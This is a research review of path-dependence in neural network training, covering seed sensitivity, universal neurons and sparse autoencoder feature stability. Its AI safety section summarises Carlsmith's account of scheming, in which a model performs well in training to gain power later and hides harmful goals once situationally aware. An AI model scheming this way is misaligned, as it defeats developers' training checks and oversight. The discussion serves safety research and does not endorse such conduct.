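In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed all random differences between two training runs by giving both copies of a network the same batches and image alterations. They then changed the weights of one copy once. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start was enough to leave a barrier between the finished networks.

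This sensitivity faded quickly during training. When Kwok and colleagues made the same small changes 0.5 per cent of the way through, the resulting barriers were much lower. Halfway through, only a very large change, about a tenth of the size of the initial weights, produced any barrier.

A barrier can also arise because two networks have the same neurons in a different order. In the earlier network with two hidden neurons, one solution has the weights (0.4, 0.2) and (−0.4, 0.2) and outputs 1 on both training examples. Swapping the neurons doesn't change the output. But halfway between the original and the swapped network, both neurons have the weights (0, 0.2) and the output drops to 0.4. Reordering one network's neurons to match the other's removes this barrier.

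Kwok and colleagues tried such a reordering, and it did not lower the barriers between their runs. Their matching method may miss the best order, but it does lower barriers between networks that started from different random weights, so they think neuron order is unlikely to explain the divergence. The networks' activity also supports this, since pairs with higher barriers had less similar activity in their last block of layers. Combining the outputs of two networks also improved accuracy more when their activity differed more. Runs that started almost identically had therefore learned somewhat different functions, although their accuracy was similar.

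A longer warm-up (the initial phase in which the learning rate rises), larger batches, and a wider and shallower network made training less sensitive, while Adam and weight decay made it more so. Even a wide network with a long warm-up was still sensitive at the very start of training.

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing network on a new task, is usually far more stable than training from random weights, though language models are a partial exception. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned several checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of the language model BERT, and on two of the five tasks the checkpoint with the most pre-training led to the highest barriers. They also fine-tuned OLMo, a model with billions of parameters, on mathematics problems, and again longer pre-training reduced stability.

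### How training forgets the initialisation scale

A network can depend on its exact starting weights and still lose other traces of its initialisation. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) studied how initialisation scale affects accuracy. They trained nine-layer image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from 25 different scales, using five optimisers, five batch sizes and ten seeds for each combination. They measured memory of the initialisation as the gap in average test accuracy between the best and worst scales.

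With plain SGD, a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, the networks reached more than 99.5 per cent training accuracy from every scale. But their test accuracy was 85.0 per cent at the smallest scale and 58.6 per cent at the largest. With Adam, AdamW and Muon, the gap was only 4 to 5 percentage points.

Training with SGD for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 left the gap almost unchanged. Higher learning rates reduced it, especially with small batches:

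| Training with SGD | Gap, batches of 16 | Gap, batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.001 | 22.8 points | 26.5 points |
| Learning rate 0.01 | 9.7 points | 23.8 points |
| Learning rate 0.1 | 4.5 points | 8.1 points |
| Learning rate 0.01 and a penalty on squared weights | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |

A well-tuned standard recipe with momentum, weight decay and altered images removed the gap entirely and gave the highest accuracy in the study.

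Das and colleagues explain these results using the model with output ab, in which gradient flow preserves the initial imbalance a² − b². Finite steps on random batches remove the imbalance at a rate per step proportional to η²/B, where η is the learning rate and B the batch size. The rate is proportional to λη for a penalty of strength λ on squared weights, and to η for Adam's rescaling. Summing whichever of these quantities applies over all the steps in a run gives a *forgetting time*, which matters more than the number of passes over the data.

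For SGD with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, this total is about 0.0007 after 300 passes and 0.012 after 5,000. With a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 16, it reaches 4.7 after 300 passes, and the gap is much smaller. The first setting would need almost two million passes to reach the same total. The penalty on squared weights has a similar threshold. With batches of 128, a total of 0.94 left a gap of 17.4 points, while a total of 4.7 left less than one point.

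Das and colleagues use these formulas to organise their results and do not claim to have proved them for real networks. Their experiments cover only one family of image classifiers. They also average over seeds, so their results don't show that different seeds reach the same solution.

Adam can remove the effect of a network's initialisation scale and yet, in the experiments of Kwok and colleagues, make training more sensitive to small changes in the weights. These findings are compatible because runs can end in different regions of weight space and be equally accurate. Das and colleagues compared average accuracy, whereas Kwok and colleagues compared positions in weight space.

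### Same test accuracy, different behaviour

Equally accurate networks can also behave differently on unusual inputs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the runs started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. On new sentences from the same source as the training data, every model scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and pairs of models agreed on 93.1 per cent of answers on average.

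McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentences designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence with the same words. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on pairs like this ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent across the models, where guessing would give 50. The models were reasonably consistent on the other five of the test's six main categories.

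Some differences between runs are luck, because a model can happen to do well on a particular set of test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 runs fine-tuning each of two sizes of BERT to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. With an unlimited supply of test examples, it would be an estimated 0.21 and 2.08 points. Real differences between runs therefore made up about 7 per cent of the variance for the smaller model and 86 per cent for the larger. Luck with the test examples could hardly explain a range from 0 to 66 per cent, though.

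The models of McCoy and colleagues also form clusters. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, measured the barriers between these models on ordinary sentences. Barriers were low among models that relied on word overlap and among models that took sentence structure into account, but high between the two groups. The second group also used a shortcut, assuming that a sentence implies any clause it contains. For example, such a model might conclude from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept.

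A model's cluster predicted its reliance on word overlap much better than the flatness of its solution did. Juneja and colleagues also found clusters in models trained to recognise duplicate questions and grammatical sentences. Models near the boundary between clusters behaved a little like those on the other side.

### Language models trained from scratch

Fine-tuning runs share their pre-trained weights, so they don't show how much pre-training varies. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied Pythia language models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. The seed determined the starting weights and which examples went into each batch.

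Average accuracy on standard tests was similar across seeds, as was the amount of linguistic information, such as parts of speech, that a simple classifier could extract from a model's activity. Individual answers were less consistent. Models with different seeds agreed at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For a question with four equally likely options, that would mean giving the same answer about 62 per cent of the time.

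Only two of the 50 runs were clear outliers, both at the largest model size. Their loss rose suddenly during training and their final accuracy was unusually low. They look more like optimisation failures than models that learned a different strategy.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models trained from five of the seeds assigned to the next word or word fragment. The runs became more alike until about step 256, as they learned how common each word is. They then moved apart until about step 2,000, as they began to use context, even though the loss kept falling in every run. After that, runs of the larger models slowly became more alike again, but runs of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. The final models agreed most on frequent words and grammatical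 words such as "the". On rare words, they differed more than they had before training.

A model's size also affects whether it learns a skill at all. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the Pythia runs on a few skills, such as continuing a repeated pattern, mostly with one prompt per skill. A skill typically appeared suddenly, at a training step that depended on the seed. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated pattern, but all ten seeds did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters.

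The delay came from learning which parts of the text to attend to. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from a checkpoint just after a skill appeared into the one just before, the earlier model gained most of the skill.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that training runs with different random seeds can split into two clusters, one that succeeds and one that fails. They gave pre-trained Qwen2.5 language models a random final attention layer and output layer, then trained them on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions, with 80 seeds per mixture. When questions made up 10 per cent of the data, the models with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it did not answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25 per cent, the level expected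 from guessing. The split also appeared in the loss, so it was not caused by measuring accuracy. All the models learned the format when they had 1.5 billion parameters or when questions made up more than 20 per cent of the data.

One group of Qwen models had failed to learn something that would have lowered its loss, and more data or a larger model fixed this. The two groups of BERT models, by contrast, had learned the task about equally well but in different ways, so the Qwen results give little reason to expect that scale alone would remove that kind of difference.

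### Predicting or changing the outcome early

A model's final behaviour could be predicted from its own earlier checkpoints or from a different run. Hebbar and Hubinger note that using a single scale from low to high path-dependence means assuming a trade-off between the two, and they leave open whether there is one. In the Pythia runs, a model's answers at step 10,000 of 143,000 agreed with its own final answers at about 0.5, roughly the same as the agreement between finished models with different seeds. At that stage, another finished run therefore predicted the model's final answers about as well as its own checkpoint did. The model's agreement with its final answers then rose until the end of training.

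How early a check works also depends on what it measures. Among the models trained on duplicate questions, those near the centre of a cluster moved further into it during training, while some near the boundary crossed it. Juneja and colleagues conclude that one could detect early which shortcut a model will end up using. In the Pythia runs, the weight statistics of the two outliers deviated long before their accuracy dropped, but van der Wal and colleagues could not reliably predict final performance from these statistics until at least step 120,000.

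There is less evidence on whether early circuits survive. One commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post pointed to *induction heads*, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. They form suddenly and at around the same point in models of many sizes, which the commenter took as evidence against path-dependence. This shows that a circuit can appear reliably, but not that it persists. Another commenter saw evidence of high path-dependence in research on "ossification", in which earlier training makes a network less able to adapt to new data.

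The single-weight experiments show that a tiny early change can redirect a run, but they don't show that anyone can choose the result. Negative starting biases in the decoder networks did steer training towards a chosen result, and the clean neurons remained after the temporary weight decay ended. But the initialisation scale had no lasting effect on accuracy under a well-tuned training recipe. Whether an early change lasts therefore depends on what it alters and how training continues. No one tried to change a model's goals or honesty in these experiments.

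### What follows for AI safety

High path-dependence would make early checks more valuable. Hebbar and Hubinger imagine a method that can confirm that a model answers questions honestly only while the model is below a certain level of intelligence. A favourable result may still hold once the model is too capable to check if early circuits persist, but if path-dependence is low, later training could reorganise the network and invalidate the result. Later training could also undo early *adversarial training*, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, because the fixes it produces might be shallow.

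But high path-dependence would also make safety harder to reproduce. Laboratories might have to copy a safe training procedure very precisely, since small differences could change how the model generalises. This would matter less if the same differences damaged the model's capabilities, because a careless copy would then not produce a capable model. High path-dependence would also make it hard to design training that reliably finds, say, the solution with the smallest circuit. Under low path-dependence, different laboratories' models would be more alike and such training would be more feasible, but steering a model early in training would achieve little.

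The BERT results suggest that a single laboratory could face this problem across runs that differ only in their seed. The 100 models came from the same procedure and had nearly the same test accuracy, so a laboratory could not have used either to tell which models relied on word overlap. Likewise, the result of a safety check on one run might not hold for the next.

A commenter on the post argued that path-dependence probably varies between training processes, and so objected to asking whether it is high or low for the world as a whole. If it does vary, developers could choose a process partly for how path-dependent it is. Das and colleagues found that the optimiser, learning rate and weight decay changed how much the initialisation scale mattered, which supports the commenter's view. The commenter added that low path-dependence is hard to establish, because it requires showing that two models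 are equivalent on practically all inputs.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith considers how the path of SGD affects the risk of *scheming*, in which a model performs well in training to gain power later. The path would not matter if enough training always led to the same kind of model, whichever kind formed first. Schemers might have an advantage because their goals can be simpler, and a disadvantage because they need extra reasoning about when to behave well. The stronger effect would then decide the outcome. Carlsmith notes that discussions of scheming often assume instead that a schemer arises fairly early and then locks itself in.

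If the path does matter, it is important whether a model acquires its goals before or after *situational awareness*, meaning that it understands its situation well enough to see the benefits of scheming. Before that point, a model with a harmful long-term goal would not hide it, so adversarial training could reveal and correct the goal. Carlsmith gives several reasons why this might fail. The training might miss some harmful goals, and developers might not know when situational awareness begins. A model pre-trained on text may already be close to it, and harmful goals can form afterwards.

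Carlsmith also discusses a scenario in which a model becomes situationally aware while its goal still earns less than the maximum reward. SGD might then change the goal to the nearest one that earns the maximum, and this could well be a goal that motivates scheming, since many goals would. One objection is that SGD moves in small steps that each have to increase the reward, and there may be no such gradual route to scheming.

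Another objection is that earlier training may have brought the model closer to the intended goal. For example, a model rewarded for collecting gold coins within each training episode might have learned to collect any round gold object. Correcting that mistake could be a smaller change than extending the goal beyond the episode. Carlsmith considers the argument from nearby scheming goals fairly strong but not decisive. If it is right, early training must both prevent harmful long-term goals and bring the model close enough to a harmless goal that earns the maximum reward.

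## Repeated training runs: whether the same features return

Networks that represent the same features can still disagree on many answers, and similar answers can come from networks whose neurons respond to different things. To find out whether features return from run to run, researchers have to match the neurons of one network with those of another, because neurons are numbered arbitrarily. How similar the networks appear depends on the matching method.

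### Correlation, assignment and subspaces

Researchers usually match neurons across training runs by correlating their activations. They run both networks on the same text and record every neuron's activation on each token (a word or word fragment). For each neuron in the first network, they find the neuron in the second whose activations correlate most strongly with its own.

Frequent features dominate the correlation between two neurons. Suppose two neurons respond equally strongly to French text, which makes up 5 per cent of the tokens. One also responds to dice and the other to aeroplanes, and each of these topics makes up 0.1 per cent. The correlation is about 0.98, although each neuron responds to two features and they share only one.

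Correlation can also miss a feature that both networks represent. In the rotated layer from the background section, each unit mixed French and dog equally. If the two features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, each unit has a correlation of 0.71 with a neuron that represents only French. If a rotation spreads French evenly over 16 neurons that also carry 15 other such features, the best correlation falls to 0.25.

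*One-to-one assignment* pairs each neuron with at most one neuron in the other network, choosing the pairs that maximize total similarity. This reveals when the networks have different numbers of similar neurons, which searching for each neuron's best match would hide. But if one network has two French neurons and the other has one, it leaves a neuron unmatched even though both networks have the feature.

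*Subspace comparison* checks whether two sets of directions span the same space. The clean layer and its rotated version match perfectly on this test, so it can detect shared information that comparing single neurons would miss, but it can't distinguish clean neurons from mixed ones.

The choice of measure may explain some disagreement in older research, most of it on vision models. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, cite one study that found very low similarity between networks with different starting weights, and another that found that networks learned the same low-dimensional subspaces but not the same individual directions.

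### Neurons that recur across seeds

Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models that had the same architecture and training data but different seeds. They correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other four, over 100 million tokens. They then recomputed the correlations after mixing the neurons of each layer with a random matrix, roughly a random rotation. This baseline shows how high the best correlation would be if individual neurons had no special role. They called a neuron *universal* if its best correlation, averaged over the four other models, exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5.

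About 1.3 per cent of neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2 met this condition (1,253 of 98,304). The share was about the same in Pythia-160M but 4.16 per cent in the small GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary. They suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons. But size alone does not explain the difference, because Pythia-160M is much closer in size to the small GPT-2 than to the medium one.

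The universal neurons look cleaner than the rest. They typically have strongly negative biases and are rarely active. Their weighted sums are usually negative and occasionally very positive, which gives them a high kurtosis. In most other neurons, the weighted sums roughly follow a bell curve. Clean neurons in the decoder networks of Jermyn and colleagues also had negative biases. But these statistics show only that a neuron is selective, not that it represents one feature.

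Direct inspection provides better evidence. Gurnee and colleagues examined many universal neurons by hand, then wrote several hundred automated tests, each measuring how much of a neuron's variance a simple label explains. They found neurons for particular words, for the previous token, for grammatical properties such as plurals, and for topics such as places in Canada. For 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron responded most strongly to the letter on its own and less to tokens that begin with it. But a rare second meaning would hardly affect the explained variance, so even these neurons may not be strictly monosemantic.

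Many of the universal neurons had near-duplicates in the same model, which raises the same doubt. Gurnee and colleagues consider that the duplicates may respond to the same common feature but to different rare ones, or that several neurons may compute the same feature with independent errors, which makes their combined output more accurate. Very few of the neurons had nearly identical weights, which is compatible with both explanations.

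The other 95 to 99 per cent of neurons are not necessarily products of chance, because networks could contain the same features in different mixtures and still have few universal neurons. Suppose a neuron in one run responds to French and poetry, and its closest match in another run responds to French and recipes. If all three features are rare and equally common, the correlation is only about 0.5, and subtracting the baseline puts it below the threshold. Universal neurons would also be rare if the networks' features really differed, or if each feature were spread over several neurons.

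### Recurring neurons during training

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, tracked universal neurons during training in five small GPT-2 models. They compared the models in pairs over 5 million tokens at three checkpoints, taken 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the way through training. The share of universal neurons was 4.74 per cent at the first checkpoint, 5.56 per cent at the second and 5.71 per cent at the third.

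More than 80 per cent of the universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. The figure was above 90 per cent in the last two layers and lower in the middle ones. This gives some support to the idea that what forms early persists, a property that Hebbar and Hubinger associated with high path-dependence. But these neurons recur across seeds, so they may persist because the data favour them throughout training. The calculation also does not check whether a neuron still responds to the same inputs. Because a quarter of training had passed before the first checkpoint, the study can't show how the neurons formed.

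Nandan and colleagues also report that setting the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, while setting all the others to zero changed them very little, even though the others make up about 94 per cent of the feedforward neurons. This result is surprising and needs replication. The effect was much larger in the first layer than elsewhere, so it does not show that universal neurons are equally important throughout the network.

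None of these measurements tracks polysemanticity. A neuron can gain or lose a rare second meaning and still be universal, or become more monosemantic without coming to match a neuron in another model.

### Large-scale structure across seeds

Networks can have similar overall organisation even when few of their neurons match. Gurnee and colleagues looked at which next tokens each neuron made more or less likely. Neurons that raise the probability of a coherent set of tokens, such as years, become more common from about the middle of the network onward. Near the very end, neurons that lower the probability of such a set suddenly become more common instead. This pattern appeared in all five medium-sized GPT-2 models and was largely the same in Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

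Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, studied how such organisation develops in a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers and eight attention heads per layer. For each head and each token in its context, they calculated a *susceptibility* by varying the head's weights slightly and comparing the model's overall loss with its loss on that token relative to the overall loss. If these two quantities tend to rise together, the susceptibility is negative, and the head probably helps to predict the token. If one tends to rise as the other falls, the susceptibility is positive, and the head probably makes the token less likely.

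Each token in context therefore has a list of 16 numbers, one per head. Wang and colleagues plotted these lists as points on a plane using UMAP, which places similar lists close together. By the end of training, the points formed a long, thin shape with distinct regions for the beginnings of words, the ends of words, numbers and repeated sequences. The shape grew thicker as the induction heads formed. Spaces and line breaks separated into a protruding group, the *spacing fin*, which they connect with counting such tokens.

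In three more models, trained with different starting weights and data orders, the same kinds of token tended to appear in the same parts of the picture, and the overall shape developed in a similar way. The four pictures also differed in some respects.

This is evidence that the data and architecture determine much of the large-scale structure, at least in a very small model. But at the end of training, a single direction explained about 95 per cent of the variance in the susceptibilities, and it mostly reflects whether the heads as a whole make a token more or less likely. Agreement on that direction alone would make the pictures look alike. The model also had no feedforward neurons, so the result does not show whether mixed neurons recur.

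### Ambiguous words in measurements of mixing

A direct study would measure how polysemantic each neuron is at successive checkpoints and compare the results across seeds. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* cites *From Tokens to Semantics* (Jiayi Wu and colleagues, 2025) for tracking how polysemanticity emerges during training, but adds that the earlier study did not check whether the inputs that make a neuron look polysemantic contain the same word.

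That check matters because a neuron for an ambiguous word such as "bank" can look mixed. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* compared neuron activity on pairs of sentences based on 407 ambiguous words. The pairs varied in whether the target words matched and whether their meanings matched. In nine models, with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the same word with different meanings produced more similar activity than different words with the same meaning. In the largest model, the average similarities were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively.

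Among pairs of test inputs that activated neurons flagged as polysemantic, about 57 per cent shared a word. This figure applies only to inputs chosen for their ambiguous words. When the researchers corrected the scores in GPT-2, they reclassified an average of 10.4 per cent of the flagged neurons across layers, and 6.5 per cent in one middle layer. They consider this a conservative estimate. The correction needs text in which people have labelled the meaning of each word, so it is hard to apply to ordinary training data.

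The same problem affects sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Between 18 and 36 per cent of the SAE features active for an ambiguous word responded to both meanings, and a dictionary four times larger gave almost the same result. The paper's claim that one feature encodes word form is less convincing. It is based on the feature's failure to distinguish the meanings of 232 words, but a feature that responds to that many words, and to almost half of all inputs, is not a detector for any one of them.

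Ambiguous words could also bias a comparison between seeds. Separately trained models see the same words, so neurons that respond to "bank" may appear in all of them. If researchers count these neurons as mixing several features, they will conclude that mixtures recur, even though each neuron may respond to only one thing. Likewise, an apparent decline in polysemanticity during training could mean that the network has learned to tell the meanings of a word apart.

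### The seed of the network and the seed of the tool

SAEs can find features spread over many neurons, but an SAE is itself a network with random starting weights, so its features can vary even when the network under study stays the same. Paulo and Belrose drew attention to this in 2025 in *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the activity of one layer of a single GPT-2 model. Each SAE had 16,384 features and kept the 64 most active on each token. All the SAEs saw the same data in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. Two features from different SAEs counted as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Their directions can be compared directly because all the SAEs describe the same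 layer. Separately trained networks don't share coordinates, so researchers have to compare their features by activity. Allowing several features to match the same partner gave nearly the same matches as one-to-one assignment.

On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs. About 52 per cent of features were stable (reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the others), and about 10 per cent were unstable (at most 5 per cent). With ten times as much training data, about 8 per cent of features were still unstable.

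The type of SAE also affected how many features were unstable. With an L1 penalty instead of a fixed number of active features, only 0.3 per cent were unstable at a similar level of activity, although reconstruction was worse. Both types were applied to the same GPT-2 model, so the difference came from the SAEs.

The size of the dictionary matters too. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained pairs of SAEs with different seeds on the outputs of one of Google's Gemini embedding models, which represent texts as lists of numbers. They used one-to-one matching with the same threshold of 0.7:

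| Features in each SAE | Features with a match | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The share of matching features falls, but their number keeps growing. Peng and colleagues explain this with a theory in which a model's representations consist of a fixed set of basic features. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently accurate dictionary must contain the most common ones. A larger dictionary also includes rarer features, for which the theorem gives no guarantee. In line with the theory, about 73 per cent of the features in an SAE of size 4,096 had a match in every larger SAE, up to size 131,072.

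### Why unstable features need not be noise

Features that rarely reappear individually can still describe activity that every SAE captures. For example, if part of a network's activity varies within a plane, many sets of directions can describe that plane about equally well, so two SAEs may learn different directions for the same activity.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on synthetic data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. They placed 20 of the features in a single plane and gave the other 80 random directions. SAEs trained with different seeds almost always found those 80 features again, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

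Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of the same effect in GPT-2. The unstable features occupied fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones, about 59 to 65 per cent of the layer's total compared with 80 or 81 per cent. The main directions of the unstable features in one SAE also accounted for the unstable features in another almost as well as that SAE's own main directions did. This comparison matters because even a random subspace with 60 per cent of the dimensions would capture about 60 per cent of the variance. They do not claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

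Removing unstable features did little harm to the SAE's reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Stable features nearly disappeared when the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatically generated descriptions of these SAEs' features could still score well, so a plausible description does not show that a feature is reproducible.

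This variation shows path-dependence in the training of SAEs, not in the training of the language model, whose weights were fixed before the researchers trained the first SAE. The results therefore don't show whether retraining GPT-2 from another seed would produce the same features.

A comparison between two language models combines both sources of variation. Peng and colleagues matched SAE features in the Gemini model with those in Nemotron, a separately developed embedding model, by their activity. Of the 131,072 features in each, about 11,000 matched at a correlation of 0.7 and about 27,000 at 0.5. The matches included features for mechanical bearings and for comments in source code. The remaining features may not be unique to one model, since two SAEs trained on the same model might also learn different features. Because the models differ in more than their seeds, the comparison can't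 isolate the effect of the seed.

Researchers could separate the two sources by training several SAEs on each of several language models that differ only in their seeds. Suppose that, judged by activity, 75 per cent of features matched between SAEs for the same model and 60 per cent matched between SAEs for different models. Only the difference of 15 percentage points would be evidence that the models themselves differ.

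### A test for mixtures that depend on the run

Even that comparison would not show why neurons are mixed. Researchers would also have to check whether the same features share neurons in different runs:

1. Train several language models on the same data from different seeds.
2. Train several SAEs on each model, keep the features that recur across them, and match these features between models by their activity.
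3. For each neuron, find the features that activate it and test whether the neuron affects the behaviour connected with each one. Exclude pairs that only reflect two meanings of the same word.
4. Count how many pairs of features share a neuron in more than one model, and compare this with the number expected by chance for features of similar frequency and depth.

In the collision model with 256 features and 1,024 neurons, about 16 of the 32,640 possible pairs of features share a neuron. Two runs would have about 0.008 of these pairs in common on average if chance alone determined the pairs, and all 16 if the data determined them completely. So if the same features returned in every run but shared neurons with different features each time, the particular mixtures would come from the run rather than the data.

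That result would still not show that the mixing was avoidable, because chance can also determine which features share a neuron when neurons are scarce. To show that the run also determines how much mixing occurs, researchers would need to find that models with the same width and loss but different seeds differ reliably in how many features share a neuron.

Researchers could then look for the source within the run by changing the order of the data while keeping the starting weights fixed, and then doing the reverse. Ding and colleagues similarly reused the same starting embeddings in modular addition. If the same pairs returned only when the starting weights were the same, the initialisation would be the source. The studies described here did not include this test, but suitable networks already exist, including the five GPT-2 models at each of two sizes and the Pythia models with ten seeds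 at each of five sizes.
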